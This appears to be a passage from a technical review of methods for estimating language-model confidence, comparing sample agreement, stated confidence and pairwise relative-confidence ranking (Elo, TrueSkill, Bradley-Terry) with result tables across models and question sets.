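Ding also compared agreement among sampled answers with other scores on 50 GPQA questions, using gpt-4.1-mini. Stated confidence was the average of ten ratings from 0 to 100, so here it took more than one request. For self-verification, the model judged its own most common answer. The combined score averaged the ranks from the separate methods. Rank correlation measures how strongly higher scores are associated with correct answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

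| Score | Questions scored | Rank correlation with correctness | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence | 39 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Self-verification | 50 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Combined score | 50 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Agreement had the highest rank correlation and stated confidence had the best AURC, but neither lead is secure. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.57 for agreement and from −0.10 to 0.49 for stated confidence.

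The AURC figures for stated confidence and agreement are not directly comparable, because the software could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, which Ding calls a favourable subset. If the model got half of the 50 questions right and the 11 missing ones were all errors, random scores would have an expected AURC of 0.36 on the other 39 and 0.50 on all 50. In that extreme case, the easier subset alone would account for the whole 0.14 gap between stated confidence and agreement.

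Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, tested agreement by having GPT-4o extract fields such as dates and tax numbers from invoices. The model extracted 73.4% of the 267 test fields correctly. Kumar measured agreement across five samples drawn at random temperatures between 0 and 1.

| Score | Requests per field | AUROC | AURC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 1 | 0.705 | 0.145 | 0.245 |
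| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.692 | 0.146 | 0.163 |
| Agreement | 5 | 0.744 | 0.138 | 0.075 |

Agreement improved the AUROC by 3.9 points over token probabilities but the AURC by only 0.007, which is too small a difference to mean much on 267 fields. Many fields tie at full agreement, at the top of the ranking, where errors affect the AURC most. Kumar also attributes the small gain to the coarse scores. Agreement was clearly better calibrated, so the extra sampling is easier to justify if someone will read the scores as probabilities.

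If a scan is blurred, every sample starts from the same unreadable text and may repeat the same misreading. Kumar's own method adds information from text-recognition software, image quality and a second, differently worded extraction. It reached an AURC of 0.043 but needed 1,072 labelled fields for training, whereas agreement needs none.

### Reasoning models

Del and colleagues ran a much larger test on three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. They drew ten samples for each question in 17 tasks, then repeatedly selected smaller groups from the ten to estimate the results with fewer samples. To combine stated confidence from several samples, they averaged it over those that gave the majority answer. The table shows the average AUROC for each type of task.

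| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Hybrid | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Hybrid | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

With equal numbers of samples, stated confidence did better than agreement on average. With eight samples, however, agreement led on AIME, law, physics and engineering. Its lead was substantial on law (0.668 against 0.594) but less than 0.01 on physics and engineering. The AIME result is uncertain because it is based on only 60 questions.

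Long reasoning may explain why agreement is less useful for these models. A model can consider and reject several answers within one reply, which resolves some of the doubt that would otherwise have appeared as disagreement between samples. In a direct test on gpt-oss-20b, agreement was a markedly weaker measure of confidence with long reasoning than with short reasoning when both used the same number of tokens.

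Combining agreement with stated confidence gave the best result. With two samples, the hybrid beat either score alone with eight, in all three groups of tasks. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone leaves two large groups of tied questions, and stated confidence ranks the questions within each group. The exact weight hardly mattered, as long as both scores had some influence.

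The advantage of combining the two scores shrank as the number of samples grew, because the scores ranked the questions more and more alike. Going from two samples to eight raised the hybrid's AUROC by 0.042 in mathematics and by about 0.02 elsewhere. A user of these models who can send more than one request therefore gets most of the improvement in ranking from the second request.

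## Asking which of two questions the model is surer of

Direct confidence and self-consistency both score each question on its own. Relative confidence estimation, which Shrivastava and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds each score from comparisons between questions. The model compares two questions it has already answered and picks the one it is more confident about, so it does not have to express its confidence as a number.

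### From answers to choices

The method uses a pool of questions, such as 250 from one exam. The model first answers each question with the direct confidence prompt. That prompt also produces a stated confidence, but the method keeps only the answer.

The software then pairs each question with n others, drawn at random. For each pair, it gives the model both questions and the model's own answers, and prompts it to choose the question it is more confident in answering correctly. The prompt does not allow a tie. The software records the chosen question as the winner and the other as the loser.

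With 250 questions and n = 15, this takes 3,750 comparisons. Each question is compared with 15 others chosen at random, and is itself chosen for another question's comparisons 15 times on average. The total varies by chance, but most questions take part in 22 to 38 comparisons. The comparisons cover at most 12% of the 31,125 possible pairs.

The last stage, rank aggregation, turns the list of winners and losers into one score per question. The simplest way is to count wins, but this ignores which questions each one was compared with. A question that won half its comparisons against easy questions should score higher than one that won half against hard ones. The most literal alternative is to find the ordering that contradicts the fewest choices, but this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore use three standard methods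 for rating players from match results, treating each question as a player.

Most of the matches have no correct result, because the model answered both questions correctly or both incorrectly. If a model answers 85% of the questions correctly, only about a quarter of random pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. The other pairs can still help indirectly to rank each question against questions from other matches.

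### Elo

The Elo system comes from chess. Every question starts with a score of 1000, and the scores change after each comparison. If W is the winner's current score and L is the loser's, the system first computes how likely this result was:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((L − W)/K))

The winner then gains K · (1 − P) points, and the loser's score drops by the same amount. The scores change more when the win was less expected.

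Shrivastava and colleagues set K to 400. When two questions rated 1000 are compared, P is 0.5, so the winner rises to 1200 and the loser falls to 800. Suppose a new question rated 1000 then beats the one at 1200. Its chance of winning under the formula was 24%, so it gains 304 points and rises to about 1304, while the other question drops to 896. If the question at 1200 had won, it would have gained only 96 points.

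The equation in the 2025 paper's main text swaps the two scores, which would give the higher-rated question the lower chance of winning. Implementations should instead follow the paper's step-by-step listing, which matches the formula above.

In this version, K sets both the scale, meaning how large a gap in scores makes a win likely, and the size of each step. Chess federations use the same scale of 400 but much smaller steps, typically between 10 and 40 points. Because K sets both here, doubling it only doubles every gap in scores between questions, so the final scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, are the same for any K.

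Steps this large give the latest comparisons too much weight. Suppose the model compares questions A and B twice, picking A the first time and B the second. Each question has won once, but Elo rates B 327 points higher. Going through the list of comparisons several times does not fix this, because the steps never shrink.

### TrueSkill

TrueSkill, which Microsoft researchers developed for online games, keeps two numbers for each question. The mean μ is the current estimate of the question's score, and the standard deviation σ measures how uncertain that estimate is. Every question starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.33.

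After each comparison, the means move by an amount that depends on both the surprise and the uncertainty. If ties are impossible, the update is:

c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser)

t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c

μ(winner) rises by σ²(winner)/c · φ(t)/Φ(t)

μ(loser) falls by σ²(loser)/c · φ(t)/Φ(t)

Here φ is the bell curve of the normal distribution and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of t. The constant β, set to 4.17, describes how much the outcome of a comparison varies by chance. The ratio φ(t)/Φ(t) is large when the winner was expected to lose. Each result also reduces both standard deviations. Before every comparison, a constant τ adds back a little uncertainty so that the scores can keep changing.

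In a first match between equally rated questions, the winner's mean rises to 29.2, the loser's falls to 20.8, and both standard deviations shrink to 7.2. If a new question beats that winner, the new question's mean rises by 5.7 and the loser's falls by 4.2, because less is known about the new question.

### Bradley-Terry

The Bradley-Terry model gives each question a positive strength s and assumes that question i beats question j with probability

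P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

If one question has three times the strength of another, it should win three comparisons in four. Bradley-Terry does not update the strengths match by match. It looks for the set of strengths that makes all the recorded choices most probable together. Writing each strength as sᵢ = e^θᵢ, the software maximises

Σ log( s(winner) / (s(winner) + s(loser)) ) − (λ/2) · Σ θᵢ²

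The first sum is over the comparisons and the second is over the questions. The second term penalizes extreme values, with λ = 0.01. Without it, a question that won all its comparisons would have no best strength, because a higher one would always fit slightly better.

Bradley-Terry and Elo use equivalent formulas for the chance of winning, although Shrivastava and colleagues describe them as different. Replacing each Elo score with K times the base-10 logarithm of a Bradley-Terry strength turns the Elo formula into the Bradley-Terry one. The methods differ in how they fit the scores, as the table shows for the two contradictory comparisons of A and B.

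| Method | Scores of A and B after A wins | Scores of A and B after B then wins |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1200 and 800 | 836 and 1164 |
| TrueSkill | 29.2 and 20.8 | 23.5 and 26.5 |
| Bradley-Terry | 7.1 and 0.14 | 1.0 and 1.0 |

Only the Bradley-Terry scores don't depend on the order of the comparisons. Elo and TrueSkill both favour the latest winner, but B's final lead is about a third of A's earlier lead under TrueSkill, compared with four-fifths under Elo.

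These differences mattered little in practice, as the three methods' average AUCs were within one percentage point of each other for every model Shrivastava and colleagues tested, presumably because each question was compared many times. They recommend starting with TrueSkill. They also suggest Elo and TrueSkill for systems that receive questions over time, since both can incorporate new comparisons without refitting everything.

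A recorded choice does not show how strongly the model favoured the winner. When token probabilities are available, Bradley-Terry can use the probability of each choice instead of a plain win or loss, but this extra detail may not matter much. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) had eight small open models compare machine-written summaries and checked the resulting rankings against human ratings. For six of the eight models, plain wins and losses gave a better overall ranking than probabilities did. Qian and colleagues attribute this to probabilities that contradict each other from one pair to the next.

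Whatever the aggregation method, the final step rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1:

confidence = (S − lowest S) / (highest S − lowest S)

This leaves the order unchanged, so it has no effect on the AUC. Ties are rare, so the tie rule hardly matters either.

### Is comparing easier than rating?

Shrivastava and colleagues give several reasons to expect better results from comparisons. Models see few realistic examples of graded confidence in training, so they may have no basis for choosing between 85% and 90%. A comparison replaces that choice with a simpler one between two options, and the other question serves as a reference point. People who help train language models also usually pick the better of two responses instead of grading each one. Shrivastava and colleagues also cite Kadavath and colleagues, who found that models judge an answer better when they can see other sampled answers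 to the same question.

The last two reasons are analogies, one to human judges and the other to comparing answers to a single question. Relative confidence instead compares different questions, which may be unrelated. Deciding whether a chemistry answer is more likely to be correct than a law answer might be no easier than rating each of them.

*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports a closer test. Six open models judged how hard medical licensing questions from the exams for US doctors (USMLE) and physician assistants (PANCE) are for human examinees. The models rated each question from 0 to 100 and, separately, picked the harder question in each of many pairs. A Bradley-Terry model turned these picks into scores. The table gives the rank correlation between the models' scores and the actual difficulty, with the pairwise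 scores based on an average of up to 5 or about 40 comparisons per question.

| Model | USMLE, rating | USMLE, 5 | USMLE, 40 | PANCE, rating | PANCE, 5 | PANCE, 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.349 | 0.384 | 0.424 | 0.411 | 0.402 | 0.439 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.396 | 0.249 | 0.296 | 0.348 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.288 | 0.297 | 0.342 | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.318 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.294 | 0.176 | 0.213 | 0.246 |
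| MedGemma 27B | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.232 | 0.131 | 0.124 | 0.158 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.077 | 0.158 | 0.174 | 0.154 | 0.056 | 0.062 |

With 40 comparisons per question, choosing beat rating in 11 of the 12 cases, but it took about 40 requests per question, while rating took one. With five comparisons, choosing still beat rating in nine cases. Most models reached about 95% of their final correlation with 10 to 15 comparisons per question. But making more comparisons did not help if the model was bad at them. Gemma 3's correlation on PANCE, for example, stayed near 0.06 however many it made.

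The results support using comparisons to rank questions by difficulty, though difficulty for human examinees is not the same as a model's chance of being right. The models were much better at telling apart questions of very different difficulty, so comparisons are least reliable for questions that belong close together in the ranking. Gemma 4, the best model, was right on 67% of the pairs where it gave the same verdict in both presentation orders, and on more than 80% when the gap in difficulty was largest.

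Other work suggests that ratings do badly mainly because of how models write numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had models score political texts for qualities such as the negativity of a campaign advertisement. Comparisons did better than ratings from 1 to 9 that the model wrote down, because the written ratings bunched on a few values. For instance, Llama 3.3 70B gave most advertisements either a 1 or an 8.

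Licht and colleagues then averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to writing "8" and 0.4 to writing "7", the weighted rating is 7.6. These weighted ratings generally matched or beat comparisons. For Qwen 2.5 72B with five worked examples in the prompt, the rank correlation with human judgments was 0.92 for weighted ratings and 0.87 for comparisons on negativity in advertisements, 0.87 and 0.84 on fear of immigration in survey answers, and 0.66 and 0.56 on grandstanding in Congress.

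On this evidence, rating a single item is not inherently harder for a model than comparing two. The model's probabilities contain finer distinctions than the number it writes, and comparisons recover some of them through text alone. A user without access to probabilities could instead average the ratings from several samples, as Del and colleagues did with stated confidence. This would be a useful baseline for relative confidence because it would separate the benefit of comparing from the benefit of sending more requests. Weighting did little to spread out the ratings from Llama 3.3 70B, which put nearly all its probability on one rating.

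Comparison might have another advantage over averaged ratings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests whether a model's confidence in an answer changes when the answer appears in the model's own message instead of the user's. If a model overrates its own answers by a similar amount on every question, this bias should largely cancel when it compares its confidence in two answers.

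### Reasoning and hidden answers

Shrivastava and colleagues changed the comparison prompt in two ways to see what the method depends on. They tested both changes on GPT-4o with Elo, which averaged an AUC of 87.2% over the fourteen question sets with the normal prompt.

In one test, they asked the model to explain its choice. The AUC fell by 0.4 points, to 86.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. They report that the model sometimes invented evidence and became confident in both answers. The prompt also doesn't test reasoning very well. Under its format, the model replies that it is more confident about a particular question "because" of some reason. A model that follows this format chooses before it explains, so the explanation can't influence the choice. In a fair test, the model would reason first and then choose.

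The other test hid the model's answers and asked it which of two questions was more difficult. The scores therefore measured difficulty and could no longer depend on the answers the model had given. The AUC dropped to 81.9%.

The 5.3-point drop suggests that much of the method's value comes from checking the answers. But the prompt that hides the answers also asks which question is harder, without specifying for whom, whereas the normal prompt asks about the model's own confidence. A prompt that hid the answers but still asked about confidence would show how much of the drop comes from each change.

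Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the difficulty scores, obtained without answers, were only 2.1 points below direct confidence, which had an AUC of 84.0%. This small gap may make the difficulty scores look better than they are, because the floor for the AUC is the model's accuracy. If GPT-4o's average accuracy were 78%, direct confidence would add 6.0 points to that and the difficulty scores 3.9, about a third less.

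Xu and colleagues found that calibration improved when the model estimated its confidence without seeing the answers. But lower estimates can improve calibration without ranking the questions any better, so hiding the answers can lower both the ECE and the AUC.

### Scores that depend on the pool

A relative confidence score has meaning only within the pool of questions that produced it. The rescaling always gives 0 to the lowest-ranked question and 1 to the highest, even if the model answered every question in the pool correctly. A score of 0.7 therefore does not mean a 70% chance of being right, and the same question can score 0.7 in a hard pool and 0.2 in an easy one. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that ratings from head-to-head matches are in general relative to the population that took part.

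The spacing between scores also depends on the aggregation method. Suppose three questions have θ values of −3, 0 and 3 in the Bradley-Terry model. Rescaling the θ values to run from 0 to 1 gives scores of 0, 0.5 and 1. Shrivastava and colleagues instead rescale the strengths, e^θ, which gives 0, 0.05 and 1. The order and the AUC are the same, but someone who read the middle score as a probability would take it to be 50% with the first method and 5% with the second.

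These scores are enough for a clinic that refers a fixed share of its cases, but a threshold chosen to limit errors in one pool should not be carried over to another.

Someone with a single new question has nothing to compare it with, unless they keep a reference pool of questions that the model has already answered and ranked. The model answers the new question and compares it with 10 or 15 from the pool. The software then fits a score for the new question while holding the others fixed. If the new question wins seven of ten comparisons against reference questions with a strength of 1, its Bradley-Terry strength is 7/3 before any penalty, since that gives it a 70% chance of winning each one. Xiong, Walker and Jiang describe a similar arrangement in which exam boards could compare new questions with those in an existing bank.

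If the user knows which reference answers are right and the reference questions resemble the new one, calibration can also turn the scores into probabilities. But the user has to make 10 or 15 extra requests to score one answer, so direct confidence is much more convenient in a chat window.

### Circular choices and presentation order

A model can choose question A over B, B over C, and C over A. No aggregation method can produce scores that agree with all three choices. If there are no other comparisons, Bradley-Terry gives the three questions equal strengths. Shrivastava and colleagues mention occasional circular preferences but do not report how often they occur.

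Qian and colleagues measured how often models judging text made circular choices by calculating the share of three-item groups that formed a loop. A judge choosing at random would produce loops in a quarter of the groups. For one quality of chatbot replies, engagingness, they report an average rate of 44%, which probably overstates the problem. Each conversation had six replies to compare, and if every pair has a single winner, at most 40% of the groups can form loops. Some pairs must therefore have had a different winner depending on which reply came first, and the count includes the resulting loops.

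Presentation order is a well-known source of error in pairwise judgments. When Xiong, Walker and Jiang showed each pair in both orders, their six models gave the same verdict both times on between 69% and 86% of the pairs. Gemma 3's verdicts were consistent on 82% of the PANCE pairs, but only 54% of those consistent verdicts were correct.

Shrivastava and colleagues do not mention randomising the order of the two questions. In their published procedure, each question is compared with 15 random opponents and always comes first in those comparisons. It also comes second about 15 times, when it is drawn as an opponent for other questions, so any preference for one position partly cancels out. The cancellation is imperfect because the number of times a question comes second varies by chance. Suppose the model picks the first question 60% of the time when the two deserve equal confidence. An average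 question that came second 7 times would win 54% of its comparisons, and one that came second 23 times would win 48%.

Order bias could distort the scores more under Elo, which gives most weight to the latest comparisons. The procedure collects comparisons question by question. If the software processes them in that order, the last questions in the file end with a run of comparisons in which they appear first, and a model that favours the first position would raise their scores. The questions at the start of the file would appear second in all their later comparisons and lose points. Shuffling the list before computing the scores would prevent this.

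Putting the two questions in random order each time guards against order bias without extra requests. Tang and colleagues do this in their benchmark, which tests models on pairs of conversations. Random ordering stops the bias from favouring particular questions, but the bias still adds noise to the comparisons. Showing every pair in both orders removes more of the bias but takes twice as many requests. Xiong, Walker and Jiang gave each question half a win when the two verdicts conflicted. Licht and colleagues averaged the probabilities from both orders, as did Qian and colleagues. If question A has a probability of 0.8 of being chosen when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, its corrected probability is 0.6.

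### Overconfidence in code models

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) uses relative confidence to look for the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate their ability, in six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Each model compared every question with five others, and the study computed Elo and TrueSkill scores from these comparisons and rescaled them. It measured overconfidence in a language as the average score for that language minus the model's accuracy on it. It also computed this measure from stated confidence.

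It reports that weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones, and that models were most overconfident in rare programming languages such as COBOL and Prolog. The strongest models appeared underconfident when measured by relative confidence.

The results from relative confidence are weak evidence for this pattern, because the method would tend to produce it anyway. In standard Elo, the winner gains what the loser gives up, so the average score stays at 1000. After rescaling, this average usually falls near the middle of the range, whatever the model's accuracy. If it is 0.5 for every model, one with an accuracy of 0.3 will look overconfident by 0.2, and one with an accuracy of 0.8 will look underconfident by 0.3. Choosing between the questions at random would give the same result. Subtracting accuracy from a relative score treats the score as a probability, which it is not, but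 the order of the scores can still be informative, for example if a model ranks its COBOL answers below its Python answers.

Stated confidence does not have this problem, because the models give it as an estimate of their chance of being right. The study's correlations are harder to trust, because the results reported for the 37 languages and for the six models are identical, including a p-value of about 0.00000002 that six data points could not produce.

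The comparison prompt also omitted the models' answers, much like the GPT-4o test in which the AUC fell by 5.3 points. The scores therefore show which programming questions a model rates as easy for itself, but cannot reflect uncertainty about a particular answer.

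## Results on five models and fourteen question sets

In February 2025, Shrivastava and colleagues compared direct confidence, hybrid self-consistency and relative confidence on Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all five, and *ConfidenceBench*, from July 2026, tests GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The comparison uses fourteen sets of multiple-choice questions in three groups:

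- **Science and technical subjects:** GPQA, MedQA (medical licensing questions), OpenbookQA (elementary science), conceptual physics, abstract algebra, college chemistry and computer security.
- **Social sciences:** professional law, business ethics, econometrics and US foreign policy.
- **Commonsense reasoning:** TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and SIQA (people's motives and reactions in social situations).

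Eight of these sets, from conceptual physics to US foreign policy, are subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The paper lists 250 questions for each set, but some MMLU subjects have fewer, such as abstract algebra and college chemistry with 100 each.

Direct confidence took one request per question, at temperature 0. For self-consistency, Shrivastava and colleagues sent the same prompt 15 times at temperature 0.7 and combined the samples with the procedure from Xiong and colleagues. Relative confidence used the direct requests plus 15 comparisons per question. A set of 250 questions therefore needed 250 requests for direct confidence, 3,750 for self-consistency and 4,000 for relative confidence.

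Where a question set had at least 100 spare labelled questions, the researchers used 100 of them to tune the rank aggregation, for example by choosing how many times Elo goes through the comparisons. They used fixed settings for the other sets. The paper describes no similar tuning for the two absolute methods, so relative confidence had a small advantage on some sets. Tuning can't explain its largest gains, on physics and chemistry, because those sets had too few spare questions.

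### Average AUC by model

The table gives the AUC averaged over the fourteen sets. The relative confidence column uses whichever aggregation method had the highest average for that model. Gains are in percentage points.

| Model | Direct | Hybrid self-consistency | Best relative method | Gain over direct | Gain over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.762 | 0.774 | 0.823 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
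| GPT-4 | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.823 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.787 | 0.811 | 0.819 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.840 | 0.854 | 0.872 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.853 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| **Mean** | **0.805** | **0.823** | **0.840** | **3.5** | **1.7** |

The paper's headline gains of 3.5 and 1.7 points are the means in the last row. For a user who is equally likely to choose any coverage, the expected share of wrong answers among those the model gives is 16.0% with relative confidence, compared with 19.5% with direct confidence and 17.7% with self-consistency.

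Relative confidence improves on direct confidence by an average of 3.5 points, of which self-consistency alone provides 1.9. The further gain from comparing questions depends heavily on Llama. Without Llama, the average gain over self-consistency falls from 1.7 points to 0.9, while the gain over direct confidence falls only from 3.5 to 2.9.

Shrivastava and colleagues attribute Claude's small gain from relative confidence to its ability to judge its confidence well in absolute terms. Claude had the highest AUC with direct confidence, but AUC also reflects accuracy, so that result may come more from correct answers than from good confidence scores. GPT-4o's direct scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better than Claude's, with an AUROC of 0.698 against 0.685, and GPT-4o still gained 3.2 points from relative confidence.

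The direct confidence results for GPT-4 are close to those from the 2023 experiments. Its AUC went from 0.889 to 0.892 on TruthfulQA and from 0.819 to 0.818 on physics. It changed more on abstract algebra, rising from 0.551 to 0.587. At least for this model, a weak run of the direct method is unlikely to explain the gain of 4.1 points.

### Differences between subjects

Averages over fourteen sets hide large differences between subjects. The next table shows the AUC of relative confidence minus that of self-consistency, in percentage points, so a positive number means relative confidence did better. It uses TrueSkill for every model to keep the aggregation method the same across columns.

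| Question set | Llama | GPT-4 | Gemini | GPT-4o | Claude | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 16.1 | 2.1 | −1.5 | 10.7 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| MedQA | 5.9 | −1.8 | −4.5 | 1.2 | −2.0 | −0.2 |
| OpenbookQA | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Physics | 14.1 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Algebra | 1.8 | 0.1 | 3.9 | −3.3 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chemistry | 26.5 | 3.1 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 10.1 |
| Computer security | 1.1 | 1.1 | −3.9 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
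| Law | 8.7 | 1.2 | 4.9 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Business ethics | −4.1 | −0.1 | 4.4 | −0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Econometrics | 6.7 | 7.6 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| US foreign policy | −0.6 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 | −1.5 | 0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.5 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −2.4 | 2.8 | −2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −5.2 | −2.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| SIQA | −1.2 | 1.6 | −2.0 | 2.1 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Relative confidence had a higher AUC than self-consistency in 26 of the 35 combinations of a model and a science or technical set, and in 12 of the 20 involving social science. On commonsense reasoning, it had the higher AUC in only 3 of 15. GPT-4o's AUC on TruthfulQA, for instance, was 0.935 with self-consistency and 0.911 with relative confidence. On CommonsenseQA, self-consistency had the higher AUC for all five models.

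There are exceptions in both groups. Self-consistency led on MedQA, a science set, for GPT-4, Gemini and Claude. It also led for GPT-4o on algebra and for Gemini on computer security and GPQA. In the commonsense group, relative confidence did better for Claude on TruthfulQA and for both GPT-4 models on SIQA.

Relative confidence's average advantage over self-consistency comes almost entirely from chemistry, GPQA and physics. On the other eleven question sets, it leads by an average of only 0.2 points. Its advantage over direct confidence is much broader. It scores higher in 61 of the 70 combinations of model and question set, and leads by an average of 2.7 points on those same eleven sets.

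The largest gap in the table, between relative confidence and self-consistency for Llama on chemistry, is partly due to a poor self-consistency result. Llama's AUC there was 0.585 with direct confidence, 0.486 with self-consistency and 0.751 with relative confidence. Relative confidence beat direct confidence by 16.6 points, and the other 9.9 points of the 26.5-point gap arise because self-consistency, with 15 samples, did worse than direct confidence with one request. Llama's self-consistency AUC was below its direct AUC on six of the fourteen sets, including GPQA (0.293 against 0.356) and physics (0.793 against 0.862). Less accurate answers, a worse ranking or both could explain this.

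Shrivastava and colleagues report the pattern by subject without explaining it. One possible reason is that science questions differ more visibly in difficulty. A physics set may contain both simple definitions and problems with several steps, a difference the model can use when it compares two questions. This would fit Xiong, Walker and Jiang's finding that models compare exam questions more reliably when the gap in difficulty is large. Everyday questions may look equally easy, and the model may get some wrong because two options are both plausible. Repeated sampling can reveal such a case when the sampled answers split between the two options.

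The prompt may also have lowered self-consistency's scores on science, because the models gave a letter without first working through the problem. Xiong and colleagues found agreement most useful on mathematics problems that the model solved in writing. If the models in the 2025 comparison had reasoned before each answer, self-consistency might have done better on chemistry and physics, though their accuracy and direct confidence would probably have changed too.

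### More comparisons per question

Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o and Llama with 5 and 10 requests per question to see whether relative confidence improves with more comparisons. They gave self-consistency the same number of samples each time. The table shows the gain of relative confidence over self-consistency in percentage points.

| Requests per question | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
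|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 15 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

Relative confidence was ahead even with five requests. Each comparison helps score two questions, while a sampled answer helps score only one. The count leaves out the initial request that produces the answers, and omitting it matters more at five requests than at fifteen. Each comparison also uses more input text than a sample, since its prompt contains two questions and their answers.

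GPT-4o did not improve further between 10 and 15 comparisons. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to noise in the model's choices, which more comparisons may not remove. If a model consistently picks a question it got wrong as the one it is more confident about, more comparisons will only confirm that question's wrong position in the ranking.

Llama's gain from using relative confidence instead of self-consistency more than doubled between 5 and 15 requests. The gain is the difference between the two methods' AUCs, both of which changed, so it could have risen because relative confidence improved or because self-consistency got worse. The second explanation is plausible for Llama, since its self-consistency AUC with 15 samples was often below its direct AUC. The paper gives separate AUCs for each method only at 15 requests, so readers can't determine how much each one changed.

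### Aggregation methods

The three ways of turning comparisons into scores gave similar averages.

| Model | Elo | TrueSkill | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.819 | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4 | 0.816 | 0.823 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.809 | 0.818 | 0.819 |
| GPT-4o | 0.872 | 0.871 | 0.868 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.863 |
| **Mean** | **0.836** | **0.840** | **0.838** |

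TrueSkill came first for three models, Bradley-Terry for Gemini and Elo for GPT-4o. Choosing the best method for each model gives an average gain over self-consistency of 1.7 points, barely more than the 1.6 points from using TrueSkill throughout. Using Elo throughout gives 1.2 points.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that TrueSkill handles noisy choices better because it tracks the uncertainty of each score. The results give this little support, since TrueSkill's average lead over Bradley-Terry, which does not track uncertainty, is just over 0.1 points. Shrivastava and colleagues also write that relative confidence beats self-consistency with any aggregation method, except on Claude. But Elo also fell short on Gemini, where it averaged 0.809 and self-consistency averaged 0.811.

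Differences on individual sets can be much larger. Gemini's AUC on MedQA was 0.725 with Elo and 0.792 with Bradley-Terry, although both methods used the same answers and comparisons. On econometrics, Elo was ahead by 3.0 points for Llama and 1.1 for Gemini. Choosing the best method separately for each set would therefore overstate how well relative confidence performs. The paper does this when it reports that, for Claude, relative confidence beat both absolute methods on 9 of 14 sets. TrueSkill alone beat self-consistency on 7, tied on 2 and lost on 5.

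### Later work on newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of this three-way AUC comparison on models from 2025 or 2026, though later studies cover parts of it. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* included OpenAI's o1, but did not measure how well its relative confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

The closest later test is by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence in single answers and, as a separate task, to choose which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The models chose before answering either question, so the task resembles the weaker version of relative confidence, in which GPT-4o did not see the answers. Steyvers and colleagues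 scored each choice separately rather than combining the choices into a ranking. One of their measures is how often the model chose the question it got right, among pairs where it got only one right.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training on one task helps with the other. They sampled several answers to each training question and measured how much they agreed. For the first task, they converted agreement into the accuracy usually found at that level and trained the model to state that number. For the second, they trained it to choose the question with the higher agreement. GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence improved considerably on new questions from the training subjects, with its AUROC on GSM8K mathematics problems rising from 0.53 to 0.76. Training on either task alone did not reliably improve the other, but training on both brought broader gains.

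Better stated confidence did not lead to better comparisons, as it should have if the models worked out a confidence level for each question and used it in both formats. This suggests that stating and comparing confidence depend on partly separate skills, although the training may also have taught the models habits specific to each format. Either way, a new model's stated confidence is a poor guide to how well relative confidence will work on it.

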